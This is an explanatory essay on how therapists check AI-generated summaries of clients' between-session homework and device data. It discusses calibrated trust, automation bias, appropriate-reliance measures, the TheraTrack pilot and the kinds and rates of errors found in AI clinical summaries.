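# How therapists check AI summaries of client data and decide how far to trust them

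## What therapists review between sessions, and what calibrated trust means

Psychotherapy mostly happens in sessions of about fifty minutes, but many therapists also assign therapeutic homework to do between sessions, such as keeping a journal, rating moods, practising a breathing exercise, or filling in a worksheet about an upsetting thought. The client's responses are raw client data, which may also include questionnaire answers and sleep and activity readings from a watch. A language model (a program that generates text after training on very large collections of writing) can now condense these records into an AI summary, a short text that the therapist usually reads before a session.

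AI summaries appeal to therapists because they can save time. But a therapist who hasn't read the client's journal can't tell whether the summary is right, and the more thoroughly she checks it, the less time she saves. So with every client she has to decide how far to trust the summary and when to go back to the records. Engineers and psychologists developed much of the vocabulary for this problem while studying pilots, ship crews and factory operators. Research with therapists is recent, and there is still little of it.

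### The material and the few minutes available for it

Homework is central to several kinds of therapy, including cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which works on the links between what people think, feel and do. *Exploring Customizable Interactive Tools for Therapeutic Homework Support in Mental Health Counseling* (Wang, Escamilla and colleagues, 2026) sorts homework into five kinds: self-monitoring, such as mood ratings and sleep logs; skills practice; cognitive exercises; planned activities and graded exposure to feared situations; and reading or work on personal values. Clients who do their homework more consistently tend to make more progress, though this correlation doesn't show how much of the progress is due to the homework.

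In a thought record, a typical cognitive exercise, the client writes down an event, the thought that came with it, and then a more balanced way of seeing it. For their research, Wang and colleagues invented a client named Elias, a first-year PhD student who fears his advisor's judgment. In one record, his girlfriend does not pick up the phone, and his automatic thought is that she is ignoring him on purpose. His more balanced thought is that she is probably working and has not looked at her phone. Elias does homework like this two or three times a week. He also logs his emotion for every four-hour stretch he is awake, in words like "overwhelmed" or "bored", and his activities for three parts of each day. If he is up from six in the morning until ten at night, these logs add up to 49 short entries a week, not counting his sleep and heart rate data.

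Besides being numerous, these records use different scales and cover different periods. A client might rate mood from 1 to 10 before and after an exercise, while a questionnaire score covers days or weeks, a watch logs sleep each night, and a journal has entries only for when the client felt like writing. The therapist is often looking for patterns across records, such as mood that drops after short nights or an automatic thought that recurs month after month. To find these by hand, she has to match dates across several documents and guess at the gaps.

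Wang and colleagues surveyed therapists about how they cope with client data before building TheraTrack, a prototype dashboard with AI summaries that they later piloted with 14 therapists. They received 41 responses and kept 27, all from licensed therapists who assigned homework at the time. They excluded eleven incomplete responses, two from people who did not use homework, and one that was gibberish. All 27 therapists assigned journaling, 26 assigned mindfulness practice, 25 assigned exercises in questioning and rewording distorted thoughts, and 21 assigned thought records. The median therapist used five types of homework.

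Their ways of keeping track were much less varied. All 27 relied on what clients told them in session. Fourteen also used paper worksheets, and five used a digital tool, such as a web or mobile app. A language model can summarize only what someone has put into digital form, and for most of these therapists, much of the client's week existed only on paper or in the client's memory.

The therapists described several obstacles. Information was scattered across verbal reports, email threads and uploaded files, and one therapist complained of having to "filter through documents and open multiple tabs". Those who worked by video had trouble exchanging worksheets. A missing worksheet was also hard to interpret, because self-reports do not show whether the client forgot the task or avoided it out of distress. Review also took time, and one therapist spoke of a "time warp" in which a goal can stall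 for months before anyone notices.

Wang and colleagues asked therapists which features would help. Ten chose tracking of changes in the client's condition, ten chose access to clients' own insights, ten chose suggestions for the next assignment, nine chose visual displays of progress, and seven chose automated summaries of progress. The sample is small, and the team recruited it through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts among therapists who already use homework, so the counts are weak evidence about the profession at large. Still, these therapists seem to have wanted context and a view over time more than a shorter text.

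### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

Researchers distinguish trusting a summary from using it. *Trust in automation*, a review by Lee and See that others still draw on for its definitions, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Trusting an AI summary therefore means believing that the text is dependable. A therapist trusts the summary of Elias's week if she expects it to be accurate before she has compared it with anything.

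Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the output. If the therapist opens the session by asking Elias about his sleep because the summary mentioned poor sleep, she has relied on it. In Lee and See's account, beliefs shape attitudes such as trust, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action if circumstances allow. Workload, self-confidence and the effort of using the system also affect whether trust leads to reliance. A therapist with four minutes and six unread journal entries may rely on a summary she doubts. Another may trust the summaries but never open one, because asking the client is quicker than logging in.

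Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See call trust above that level overtrust and trust below it distrust. Two refinements matter for summaries, because a summary mixes different kinds of statement. Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of the system as a whole. Suppose a therapist has found over several months that the summaries count completed worksheets correctly but often give the wrong reason for a drop in mood. If she accepts the counts but reads the journal herself whenever a summary gives a reason, her trust is calibrated and specific to the function. If she also becomes warier in a week when the client's watch was broken, her trust is specific in time as well. Resolution is how finely trust tracks changes in capability. If a therapist's confidence slips from 8 to 7 out of 10 while the accuracy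 of the summaries falls from 95 to 60 per cent, her trust has poor resolution, even if 8 was a sensible figure at first.

People can rely on automation too much or too little. Overreliance means accepting output that is wrong. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its crew failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. A therapist's mistake would be less dramatic. If the summary lists Elias's homework as missing when he did it on paper, she might begin the session by exploring why he avoids it. Underreliance means rejecting output that is right, as some paper-mill operators did when they refused to use automated controllers. A therapist might dismiss a summary's statement that Elias's mood falls after calls with his advisor, even though his entries support it, because she has already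 decided that his relationship is the problem.

Automation bias is a standing tendency to follow automated output and discount evidence against it. A single case of overreliance does not establish it, since a therapist can make a reasonable bet on a usually accurate summary and lose. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking". The definition covers two kinds of error. In a commission error the person follows a wrong output: the summary describes a client as improving, the therapist has heard otherwise from the client, and she spaces out the sessions anyway. In an omission error the person fails to notice or act because the system gave no prompt. A client writes a hopeless passage in a journal, the summary leaves it out, and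 the therapist never raises it. (The gap in the summary is itself an omission, in a different sense; the omission error is the therapist's.)

In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish weak from strong automation bias, a distinction that applies to both kinds. In the weak form, the user does not consult contrary evidence that they could easily have checked. In the strong form, the user knows of the evidence and follows the system anyway. The therapist who never opened the journal shows the weak form, which they liken to complacency and regard as plausibly negligent. If she had read the hopeless passage and still planned her session around a summary that contained no warning, she would show the strong form. The two forms call for different remedies, because easier access to the journal might help with the weak form but not with the strong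 one, where the therapist has already read the passage.

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) treats automation bias as a threat to psychologists' clinical judgment, but it is a perspective paper, and the experiment it cites for this involved physicians. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, raises the concern that fluent, assured language can convey more confidence than the output deserves, and so might make automation bias more likely. This concern applies to written summaries, but none of the studies in the review tested it directly.

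### What a trust rating leaves out

Researchers usually measure trust in a system by asking its users. In the TheraTrack pilot, therapists rated their agreement with the statement "I trust the AI summary and assistant" on a five-point scale. This rating is useful because therapists probably won't use a tool they distrust. However, it cannot show whether their trust is calibrated, because calibration depends on how well trust matches the summaries' accuracy, and the rating measures only trust. Suppose two therapists both circle 5, but one works with summaries that are right 19 times out of 20 and the other with summaries that are right 12 times out of 20. The second therapist is badly overtrusting, but the ratings alone would not reveal it.

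A single rating also averages over everything the system does. A therapist who rightly trusts its worksheet counts and doubts its explanations of mood might circle 3, but so might a colleague who doesn't know which parts to trust.

Self-reported ratings predict behaviour only loosely. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of .425 between people's self-reported reliance on an AI system and their tendency to follow its recommendations, which is about 18 per cent of the variation. People who made more use of the underlying evidence reported lower reliance on the system, while those who made more use of its explanations reported higher reliance. If the same holds for therapists, some of the lower ratings will come from those who check the evidence most.

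An older result in Lee and See's review is consistent with this. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman measured people's general tendency to be complacent about automation. In one condition, the more complacent people caught 53.4 per cent of automation failures, compared with 18.7 per cent for the others, although one would expect them to catch fewer. Lee and See speculate that people who trust readily may also be better at adjusting their trust, but say this needs further study.

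Raees and Papangelis (2026, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice appropriately. They concluded that trust and confidence ratings do not necessarily show whether reliance is appropriate. A person can report high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them. Twenty of the experiments used lay people or crowd workers, so the review is stronger evidence about the limits of these ratings than about clinicians.

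### Two measures of appropriate reliance

The obvious alternative is to watch what people do and count how often they accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. But Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that these counts don't distinguish people who relied on the advice from people who already held the same view. If the therapist already thought that Elias's mood follows his sleep, and the summary contains the same observation, her agreement doesn't show that she relied on it.

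Their remedy is to take the judgment twice. The person decides alone, then sees the advice, then decides again. With a right or wrong answer at each of the three points there are eight possible combinations. Schemmer and colleagues discard the four in which the first judgment and the advice agree. From the other four they build two ratios:

Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person adopted the advice, out of all cases in which the person was wrong and the advice was right.

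Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person kept to their first judgment, out of all cases in which that judgment was right and the advice was wrong.

Both run from 0 to 1, and 1 is ideal. In an invented example, a therapist spends some months writing down a one-line reading of each client's week before she opens the summary, and a colleague with the full records later determines which was right. In 15 cases her first reading and the summary differ, with one right and the other wrong.

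| Her first reading | The summary | Her final reading | Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Rightly adopts the summary | 7 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Rightly keeps her own view | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | 3 |

Her relative AI reliance is 7 out of 10, or 0.70, and her relative self-reliance is 2 out of 5, or 0.40. She takes correction well, but she gives way too easily when she is right.

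Taken together, the two numbers also suggest that she is hardly telling good summaries from bad ones, which neither number shows alone. She sided with the summary in 10 of the 15 disagreements. If she had followed the summary at random two times in three, without looking at the records, she could have expected scores of about 0.67 and 0.33. Her actual scores are barely better. The second figure is based on only five cases, so one different decision would move it by 0.20, and a real assessment would need many more cases.

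Schemmer and colleagues also require that the person and the AI together outperform both the person alone and the AI alone before reliance counts as appropriate. In these 15 cases the therapist was right 5 times on her own and 9 times with the summary's help. But the summaries were right 10 times, so she would have done better still by accepting every one of them. For therapy this result is incomplete, because the test counts all errors equally, and missing a hint of self-harm is more serious than misjudging a trend in sleep. Schemmer and colleagues note that appropriateness also has an ethical side, because people have a duty of oversight in high-stakes decisions.

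Their own experiment shows that people's reliance on AI advice can change while their trust ratings stay almost the same. They had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a model that was normally 86 per cent accurate. For the test they picked reviews on which the model was right exactly half the time, no better than chance. Participants, who got no feedback during the main task, still rated their trust at about 4.4 on a seven-point scale, slightly above the midpoint. Some of them also saw the words that had influenced the model highlighted. This group was better at accepting correct advice. Its relative AI reliance was 39 per cent, against 30 per cent in the group without highlighting, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance stayed near 70 per cent in both groups, and the trust ratings were also similar, at 4.40 and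 4.45.

Clinical researchers have begun to use the measures, so far with physicians. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone and then again after seeing an AI system's answer and its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Relative AI reliance was 64.3 per cent and relative self-reliance was 64.6 per cent, so physicians still gave up a correct answer in about a third of the cases where they had been right and the system wrong. The self-reliance figure is based on 48 decisions, with a margin of error from 51 to 78 per cent. The questions were also exam-style, with one correct answer, whereas two good therapists can read the same journal entry differently. In therapy, the measures fit best for questions the records can answer, such as whether a client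 completed the exposure task or whether low mood followed nights of little sleep.

Both measures require the therapist to record a judgment before she sees the summary. That is easy to arrange in an experiment, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used some version of this sequence. In ordinary use, a therapist opens the summary first, because it is meant to spare her the reading. Nobody can then reconstruct what she would have thought without it, even from detailed software logs. A clinic that wanted the figures would have to ask its therapists to read the raw client data and record their judgments before opening the summary, for at least a sample of clients. That would take up some of the time the tool was meant to save, and it may make the therapists more careful than usual.

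## How a summary is made from client data, and where errors enter

A language model writes a summary from a prompt, which combines instructions with whatever client records the software has attached. Wang and colleagues published the prompts for TheraTrack, so readers can trace a summary of Elias's week from his entries to the finished text. Several things can go wrong before the model starts writing.

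### From Elias's entries to the finished text

TheraTrack first merges everything Elias has submitted into one JSON file, a plain-text format that labels each item so that other programs can find it. His homework goes in by date, but his sleep, heart rate and activity reach the summary only as averages or ranges. Suppose he sleeps eight hours on five nights and three hours on the two nights after he meets his advisor. The average is 6.6 hours, which looks like mild tiredness. A range of three to eight hours would show that he had at least one three-hour night, but not when. Any worksheets left on paper are missing, and his questionnaire scores may be too. Wang and colleagues say the summaries cover these scores, but the prompt's list of inputs doesn't include them, and the dashboard displays them in a separate panel.

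Next, the software classifies the request as either a request for a summary or a question the therapist has typed to the chat assistant. It gives each question a category, such as journaling or risk, and a scope, such as "recent" or "comparative". For a recent question, the model may use only the latest data. If the therapist asks whether Elias has worried about his career before, and the software labels the question "recent", she could get the reply "Insufficient data" even though his entries from two months ago mention that worry often.

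The software then retrieves the homework, journal text, device data and therapist preferences that match the request. If this step misses an entry, even a highly capable model can't write about it.

In the fourth step the software assembles the prompt from the instructions, the retrieved records and the settings the therapist chose when she set up her dashboard. With "Basic Overview" the model covers everything briefly in one paragraph, while "Detailed Analysis" produces a report with seven fixed headings, from reading materials to risk alerts. The summary puts the therapist's priorities first and the rest under "Other observations". If she has set homework reporting to "none", the model reports only whether Elias handed anything in. If she chose her priorities in September, the summary might therefore leave out an important change from November or put it near the bottom.

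The instructions include sensible safeguards. The model has to use only the records provided, write "No data" where something is missing, and report conflicting entries without resolving them. It must not offer diagnoses or recommendations. But some of the instructions conflict. The model should avoid "hidden inferences", yet it should also relate changes in sleep and heart rate to stress where relevant. It should describe signs of risk with cautious words like "possible", while a general rule requires phrasing "without hedging". Nobody can be sure which instruction the model will follow in a given summary.

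Finally, GPT-4o writes the text. Wang and colleagues set its temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each word, to 0.7. Researchers who want repeatable output usually set the temperature near 0, where a model almost always picks the most likely word. At 0.7, two summaries of the same week can differ in wording and sometimes in what they mention.

TechTarget reported on a test of 100 medical summaries by GPT-4o and Llama 3, an open model from Meta, in which researchers found unsupported statements from both. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is several generations old, so a current model would probably make fewer mistakes of this kind. It still couldn't recover information missing from its input, such as a paper worksheet, a bad night hidden in an average, or an entry that the software failed to retrieve.

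TheraTrack itself has no measured error rate, because the pilot tested usability and trust, not accuracy. All 14 therapists also saw data for the same invented client, whose records were well filled in. Real records have more gaps and contradictions, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

### What the errors look like

A fabrication is often hard to spot because it fits the client. In *Performance of Open-Source Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, a model listing clinical clues from interview notes sometimes included disturbed sleep for a patient with depression when the notes contained nothing about sleep. Many depressed people sleep badly, so a clinician would have little reason to question it. A summary of Elias's week might likewise include a plausible claim that he puts off opening his advisor's emails, even though he never wrote that.

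Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited three commercial AI scribes, programs that draft a clinician's note from a consultation. For some telephone consultations, two of the three products recorded a physical examination that hadn't happened. In one of these calls, the clinician had said that an examination wasn't possible, but the note still described the patient's rash as an examination finding.

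Omissions are harder to notice because nothing on the page shows that something is missing. In *When the Chart Is Watching Back*, published in Family Therapy Magazine, family therapist Ezra Lockhart compares the AI summary of one online session with his own notes. The summary left out the client's statement that "my therapist broke up with me after 13 years", which he saw as part of a pattern in her relationships. It included her denial of current safety concerns, but not the history of abuse and the boundary testing that made him want to keep watching for risk. A single session can't show how often summaries omit such details, and Lockhart, who ran the session, judged the summary by the standards of his own school of therapy.

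A summary can also be factually correct but leave out what matters most. In one of Elias's thought records, the automatic thought is that AI will replace him very soon. His new thought is that this is probably true, but he can't do anything about it, so why worry? He filled in every field, so a summary could correctly describe the record as complete, but a therapist reading the entry would see that he hasn't really questioned the thought.

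Wrong dates matter in therapy because so much depends on the order of events. Suppose Elias writes at 1 a.m. on Tuesday that today was awful, meaning Monday. If the file dates the entry to Tuesday, the awful day seems to follow a short night, when it actually came before it. One of the AI scribes that Fox and colleagues audited made a related mistake. When a patient said that a pain had started yesterday, it printed a calendar date based on the day the researchers ran the recording. Scores can also be misread if the scale is unclear, since 8 out of 10 is good on TheraTrack's mood scale but bad on a distress scale.

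An unsupported link is a connection the records don't support between two facts that may both be true. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes an AI summary that attributed an increase in a patient's diabetes medication to worsening diabetes. According to the full record, the doctor raised the dose because the patient had tolerated the starting dose, and the blood test that would have shown any worsening had not yet been done. In Elias's case, the records might show a bad night and a skipped worksheet, and the summary might add that he skipped the worksheet because he was tired, when he may have been avoiding it. Therapists want summaries partly to find such connections, so a false one could easily shape the session.

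Sometimes the model attaches a fact to the wrong person. Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues (2026), in *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists*, had GPT-3.5 rewrite psychiatrists' notes in plain language for patients. One patient found it hard to set boundaries with her mother, but the rewritten note attributed this difficulty to her father.

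Summaries also tend to drop uncertainty. On one of the recordings that Fox and colleagues used, the patient's answer to a question about allergies is inaudible, but the note listed a definite allergy to aspirin. In another case the clinician offered a choice between two antibiotics, and the note listed both as prescriptions. Similarly, if Elias wrote "maybe I'm just not cut out for this" in his journal, a summary might report that he believes he is unsuited to research. Small changes of wording can also matter. Ozkara Menekseoglu and colleagues found that "No suicidality" was changed to say the patient "does not express any suicidal thoughts". To a psychiatrist, suicidality covers intentions and behaviour as well as thoughts, so the new sentence rules out less than the original.

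Finally, a summary can give too much weight to a vivid entry. After students kept emailing him out of hours, Elias wrote "I want to quit my job", then added more calmly that he had probably done the same to his own teachers. If the summary opens with his wish to quit, his therapist may plan the session around a moment of irritation. Checking the statement against the records won't reveal the problem, since Elias did write it. She would have to read enough of his other entries to see that the remark was unusual.

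### How often errors occur in medical notes and summaries

Most error counts so far come from physicians' notes. The largest sentence-by-sentence check by clinicians comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They ran 18 experiments, most with different prompts or workflows, and used GPT-4 at temperature 0 to produce 450 notes from consultation transcripts. Nearly all the consultations were mock primary care visits. Fifty doctors checked the notes, with two for each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

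Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47 per cent) had no support in the transcript. Of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, the notes left out 1,712 (3.45 per cent) that the doctors thought should have been included. The rates per note are higher. A note had about 29 sentences, so there was one unsupported sentence for every two or three notes. Each note also had nearly four omissions on average. The doctors classed an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the diagnosis or treatment. They classed 44 per cent of the unsupported sentences as major, compared with 17 per cent of the omissions. But there were more major omissions (286) than major unsupported sentences (84), because omissions were much more common overall.

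Of the unsupported sentences, 43 per cent were inventions and 30 per cent reversed a fact, for example by recording a symptom the patient had as absent. Another 17 per cent mixed up unrelated topics, and 10 per cent gave a cause nobody had mentioned.

The wording of the prompt made a large difference. In one comparison across 25 notes, Asgari and colleagues cut major omissions from 24 to 10 and major unsupported sentences from 4 to 1 by giving the model more precise instructions, such as to write "unknown" where information was missing. They also had the model extract a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note, hoping this would organise the details more precisely, but major omissions rose from 24 to 47 and major unsupported sentences from 4 to 25. Any tool that processes records in stages could have the same problem. All seven authors worked for Tortus AI, and their first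 prompts came from the company's own product, so they had an interest in good results, though they did report the failures.

Fox and colleagues instead counted how many notes contained errors. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations, none with real patients, through the three scribes and obtained 565 notes. AI models flagged 13,678 possible errors in the notes, of which 5,898 seemed important enough to examine further. Each of these went through two more AI reviews designed to refute it, with a third model to break ties. The 618 findings that were not refuted came from 177 notes, or 31.3 per cent. Leaving out invented identities and dates, which might not occur in a clinic where the scribe has access to the patient's record, lowers the rate to 24.8 per cent.

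Clinicians checked only small samples of this work. A physician among the authors upheld 20 of 21 findings, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. The samples also included 13 possible errors that the AI reviewers had rejected, but the clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine. Either the strict AI review missed many real errors, or clinicians tend to agree when shown a suspected error.

The figure of one note in three also depends heavily on how strict the reviewers are. When Fox and colleagues replaced the AI model's strict instruction with a lenient one, the share of possible errors it confirmed rose from 9.3 to 79.0 per cent. Depending on the standard, between 28 and 97 per cent of the sampled notes contained an error. The Fox and Asgari studies both used PriMock57, a public set of mock consultations. On that set, Fox and colleagues found at least one error in 43.4 per cent of notes.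 Asgari's doctors, who also counted minor omissions, found an average of nearly four omissions per note. The systems also differed, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to how errors were counted. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites published rates of unsupported content from 1.47 to 61.6 per cent.

Unlike scribes, which work from a conversation, TheraTrack works from written records that build up over time. Two medical studies comparing AI and clinician summaries come closer to that task. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 physicians reviewed summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing whether a physician or an AI had written them. The AI summaries averaged 2.91 errors and the physicians' summaries 1.82, although the reviewers rated their overall quality about the same. The potential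 for harm was low for both, at 0.84 for the AI summaries and 0.36 for the physicians' on a scale from 0 to 7. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, clinicians identified 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in those by other clinicians. A therapist who distrusts AI summaries because of their mistakes would find mistakes in a colleague's summaries too.

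### Psychotherapy, and the effect of fluent wording

There is much less evidence from mental health care. *AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews* (Gülegen, Haaf and colleagues, 2026) used six simulated interviews. *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation* included psychologists, but it collected their opinions of the notes and did not count errors. The psychologists and physicians rated the notes somewhat lower for accuracy and thoroughness than for clarity.

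Two studies counted errors, and both found many. Ozkara Menekseoglu and colleagues found 134 errors in 20 notes rewritten by GPT-3.5, or 6.7 per note. The most common type was speculation, which appeared in 19 of the 20. But GPT-3.5 is even older than GPT-4o, and the prompt asked for empathetic language, which may have encouraged some of the embellishment. The three psychiatrists who coded the errors also agreed slightly less than researchers usually require. In *Performance of Open-Source Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, 30.2 per cent of the clues that the model drew from Korean interview notes had no support in the text, compared with 13.4 per cent when the same notes were in English. If the pattern holds for other languages and newer models, therapists whose clients write in a language other than English have more reason to be careful.

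In *TN-Eval*, the study closest to therapists' own work, Shah, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected notes by therapists and several language models on 50 counselling conversations, most of them short. Nine other licensed therapists then evaluated the human notes and those by two of the models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large. They checked whether the transcript supported each sentence and rated each note as a whole from 1 to 5.

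| Author of the notes | Sentences supported by the transcript | Rating for faithfulness | Rating for overall acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 87.0% | 4.43 | 2.34 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.5% | 4.68 | 3.34 |
| Mistral Large V2 | 71.8% | 4.90 | 3.73 |

The two methods gave opposite results. When checked sentence by sentence, the AI notes were clearly less accurate than the human notes, with about three in ten sentences unsupported. Yet the therapists rated the AI notes as more faithful to the conversation and more acceptable overall. Shah and colleagues think the therapists mistook fluency for accuracy. The sentence check is more dependable because pairs of therapists agreed on it far more often than on the ratings.

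The AI notes also covered more of what a good note should contain, so therapists may have rated them higher on everything for that reason rather than for their fluency. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the therapists knew who had written each note. Fluent wording could still hide errors, whereas a hurried human note looks incomplete. In the study by Ozkara Menekseoglu and colleagues, one psychiatrist recorded a phone call in a few bullet points, one of which was just "supportive conversation". GPT-3.5 rewrote this as a description of a compassionate conversation that addressed any concerns the patient may have had. The new sentence reads like a fuller account, but the researchers who compared the two versions judged that it rested on unproven assumptions. Because supported and unsupported statements are written in the same tone, a therapist can't tell from the wording which ones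 to check.

None of these studies tested a summary of journals, mood ratings and sleep data, so the medical figures don't transfer directly. Typed entries avoid some of the problems scribes have, such as inaudible names on a recording. But a scribe's note covers one conversation, while a homework summary may draw on months of entries with different dates and scales. How often a model gets the connections between entries wrong is still unknown.

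## Two routes to trust: sceptical therapists and ready trusters

The wording of a summary gives few clues to its errors, so a therapist has to base her trust on something else. In the pilot of TheraTrack, the dashboard that summarises Elias's records, some therapists said they came to trust the summaries by comparing them with other information and asking where statements came from. Others said they trusted the summaries almost from the start and were reassured that they could check the client's records.

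### Fourteen therapists and one invented client

Wang and colleagues ran the pilot between March and May 2025. They found candidates through mailing lists, LinkedIn and referrals, invited each one individually, and paid participants $25. The 14 therapists, 12 women and two men, had practised for one to 26 years. Five had only heard of AI tools, and six had used them for general tasks such as brainstorming. Two had experimented with AI in mental health work away from clients, and one already used it in her work with clients.

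Each therapist attended one session. The researchers first spent three to five minutes demonstrating the summaries, the homework records and the chat assistant. The therapist then explored the dashboard for 15 to 20 minutes, thinking aloud and treating Elias as a real client. An interview and a short survey took another 45 to 50 minutes.

In the survey, which used a five-point scale, 11 of the 14 therapists strongly agreed that the summaries helped reduce their workload, and nine strongly agreed that they would recommend the dashboard to other therapists. Seven were clearly willing to use it long term. Three were more reserved, possibly because they were unsure how it would fit their practice or how clients would respond to it.

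Eight therapists reported strong trust in the AI summaries, and the other six reported moderate trust. So at least three of the 11 who strongly agreed that the summaries saved work did not strongly trust them. These views are compatible, since a rough draft can save time even if the reader plans to correct it. The ratings also apply to the chat assistant, because the survey covered both in a single question.

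Eight out of 14 is also a very imprecise figure. Even in a random sample of therapists, it would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from about a third to four-fifths. This one was not random, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it may lean towards people who are comfortable with technology. *Psychotherapists' Trust, Distrust, and Generative AI Practices in Psychotherapy* (Kuang, Pope and Zhang, 2026) cites a survey in which 71 per cent of mental health practitioners had not brought AI tools into routine care. A therapist who would never open an AI summary was unlikely to volunteer more than an hour to try one, so the sceptics in the pilot were people with doubts who were still willing to be persuaded.

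### Checking before trusting

Wang and colleagues' main example of a sceptic is P1, a therapist who had two years of practice and had only heard of AI tools. She sometimes worried about the assumptions the AI was making and the connections it drew. She could ask, "What information did you use to make that assumption or connection?" and then agree or disagree based on her own clinical reasoning, which she said built her trust.

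If the summary said that Elias felt low on Thursday because he had slept badly, a therapist following P1's approach would ask the assistant which records support this. The assistant might cite a short night and the thought record about his girlfriend not answering the phone. The therapist might decide that the unanswered call explains his mood better. She would then accept that he slept badly and felt low, but reject the claim that one caused the other. This method depends on the assistant reporting its sources accurately, and the assistant runs on the same model that produced the summary.

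P5, who had four years of practice, said she was "not just blindly trusting what the AI says". She looked at detailed logs of the client's thought records, which showed which parts the client was engaging with and when. These logs were part of the AI summaries, according to a note Wang and colleagues added to her quotation. If so, P5 was reading more of the AI's account and had not yet compared it with what the client wrote. Elsewhere, she said she wanted to make sure she was looking at things right and hadn't missed anything, especially in the homework completion trends. Here she seems to be checking herself at least as much as the AI.

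P7, who had one year of practice, also checked both the summary and her own thinking. She described comparing what the client says with the summary to see which patterns matched, but said a mismatch didn't mean the summary was wrong. She also said the AI output sometimes included something she had not considered, which helped her double-check her thinking and made her more confident in her plans.

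Using each reading to test the other makes sense because one reader of a journal can notice what another missed. But their agreement is weaker evidence if one reading has influenced the other. Suppose P7 opens the summary first and learns that Elias is worried about his career. When she turns to his entries, she finds career worries in many of them and gives less attention to his fear of his advisor's judgment. Her reading now matches the summary partly because she was looking for what she had read there. She could avoid this by reading a few entries first.

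Therapists told Wang and colleagues that they grew more cautious when a summary emphasised themes that differed from their own impressions, and that they had to stop and think about why. They did not assume that either version was better. The summaries spared them some reading but also created a new task, reconciling two accounts of the same client.

It is hard to say how much of this checking would happen in a clinic. The researchers had told the therapists to review every section of the dashboard, so they had to look at the charts and records as well as the summary. None of them had worked with Elias before, so when P7 described comparing a summary with what her client said last week, she was presumably describing how she works or would expect to work. The sceptics explained how they would come to disagree with a summary, but Wang and colleagues don't describe any therapist finding a mistake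 in Elias's summary or rejecting a statement in it.

*TherAIssist* (2025), a study of an AI tool for art therapy homework, does contain an example of a therapist noticing the sort of unwarranted assumption that P1 was worried about. The tool's designers had told the AI to summarise clients' work without interpreting it, yet two of the therapists found that the summaries could mislead. One of them, who valued the summaries overall, described how the AI wrote of a beautiful summer, compared a can in a client's picture to a "canned universe", and concluded that the work symbolised the client's desire to escape reality. This is an anecdote about a different tool, and the meaning of a picture is more open to dispute than the number of worksheets a client has finished.

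### Trusting from the first impression

P3, who had been in practice for 18 years, by contrast "did not have a reaction to not trusting the summary", and her first impression of it was very good. P13, with eight years of practice, said she trusted TheraTrack because it gave her the summary and supported it with raw data. P12, with 15 years, said that knowing the AI based its feedback on what the client had provided, and seeing how well it performed, helped build her trust.

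Wang and colleagues describe this as a sequence in which the summary's detail and presentation made a good impression, which the visible link to the client's data then confirmed. Participants found it hard to imagine that TheraTrack could make things up, because they could look up the data behind each statement. That conclusion goes too far, since access to the records lets a therapist discover a fabrication but doesn't prevent the model from writing one or draw attention to what the summary leaves out. Wang and colleagues make much the same point in their discussion, warning that traceable summaries can still omit context or contain plausible errors.

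P12's second reason is also weaker than it appears. She could see that the summary was clear and responded to Elias's data. To know how well it performed, she would have needed to compare it with his entries or find out later that it had been right. She had only 15 to 20 minutes with an unfamiliar client, so she had little opportunity to check the entries and no opportunity to see whether the summary proved right.

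P3 readily trusted the summaries and had no doubts about their accuracy, but she had other concerns about the tool. She wondered how clients would feel about seeing such a display and whether it could harm them. She was also concerned about privacy, and insisted that anything TheraTrack recorded needed the same protection as the rest of a therapy record.

Among the ready trusters, P13 came closest to describing a check. She looked at the charts first because they gave her an overview and shaped how she read the summary. If a chart showed that the client was sleeping less than usual, she knew to look in the summary for what might be affecting his sleep. She could then notice if the chart and the summary gave different sleep figures, but she relied on the summary for the cause of the poor sleep, which a chart of hours slept can't confirm.

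Otherwise, the therapists spoke only of being able to read the raw data themselves if they ever felt that the AI had made an unwarranted assumption. Wang and colleagues don't report how often anyone opened an original entry, so we can't tell from the pilot whether the ready trusters checked less than the sceptics. The ready trusters gave the availability of the data as a reason for trust, but didn't mention anything they had found in it.

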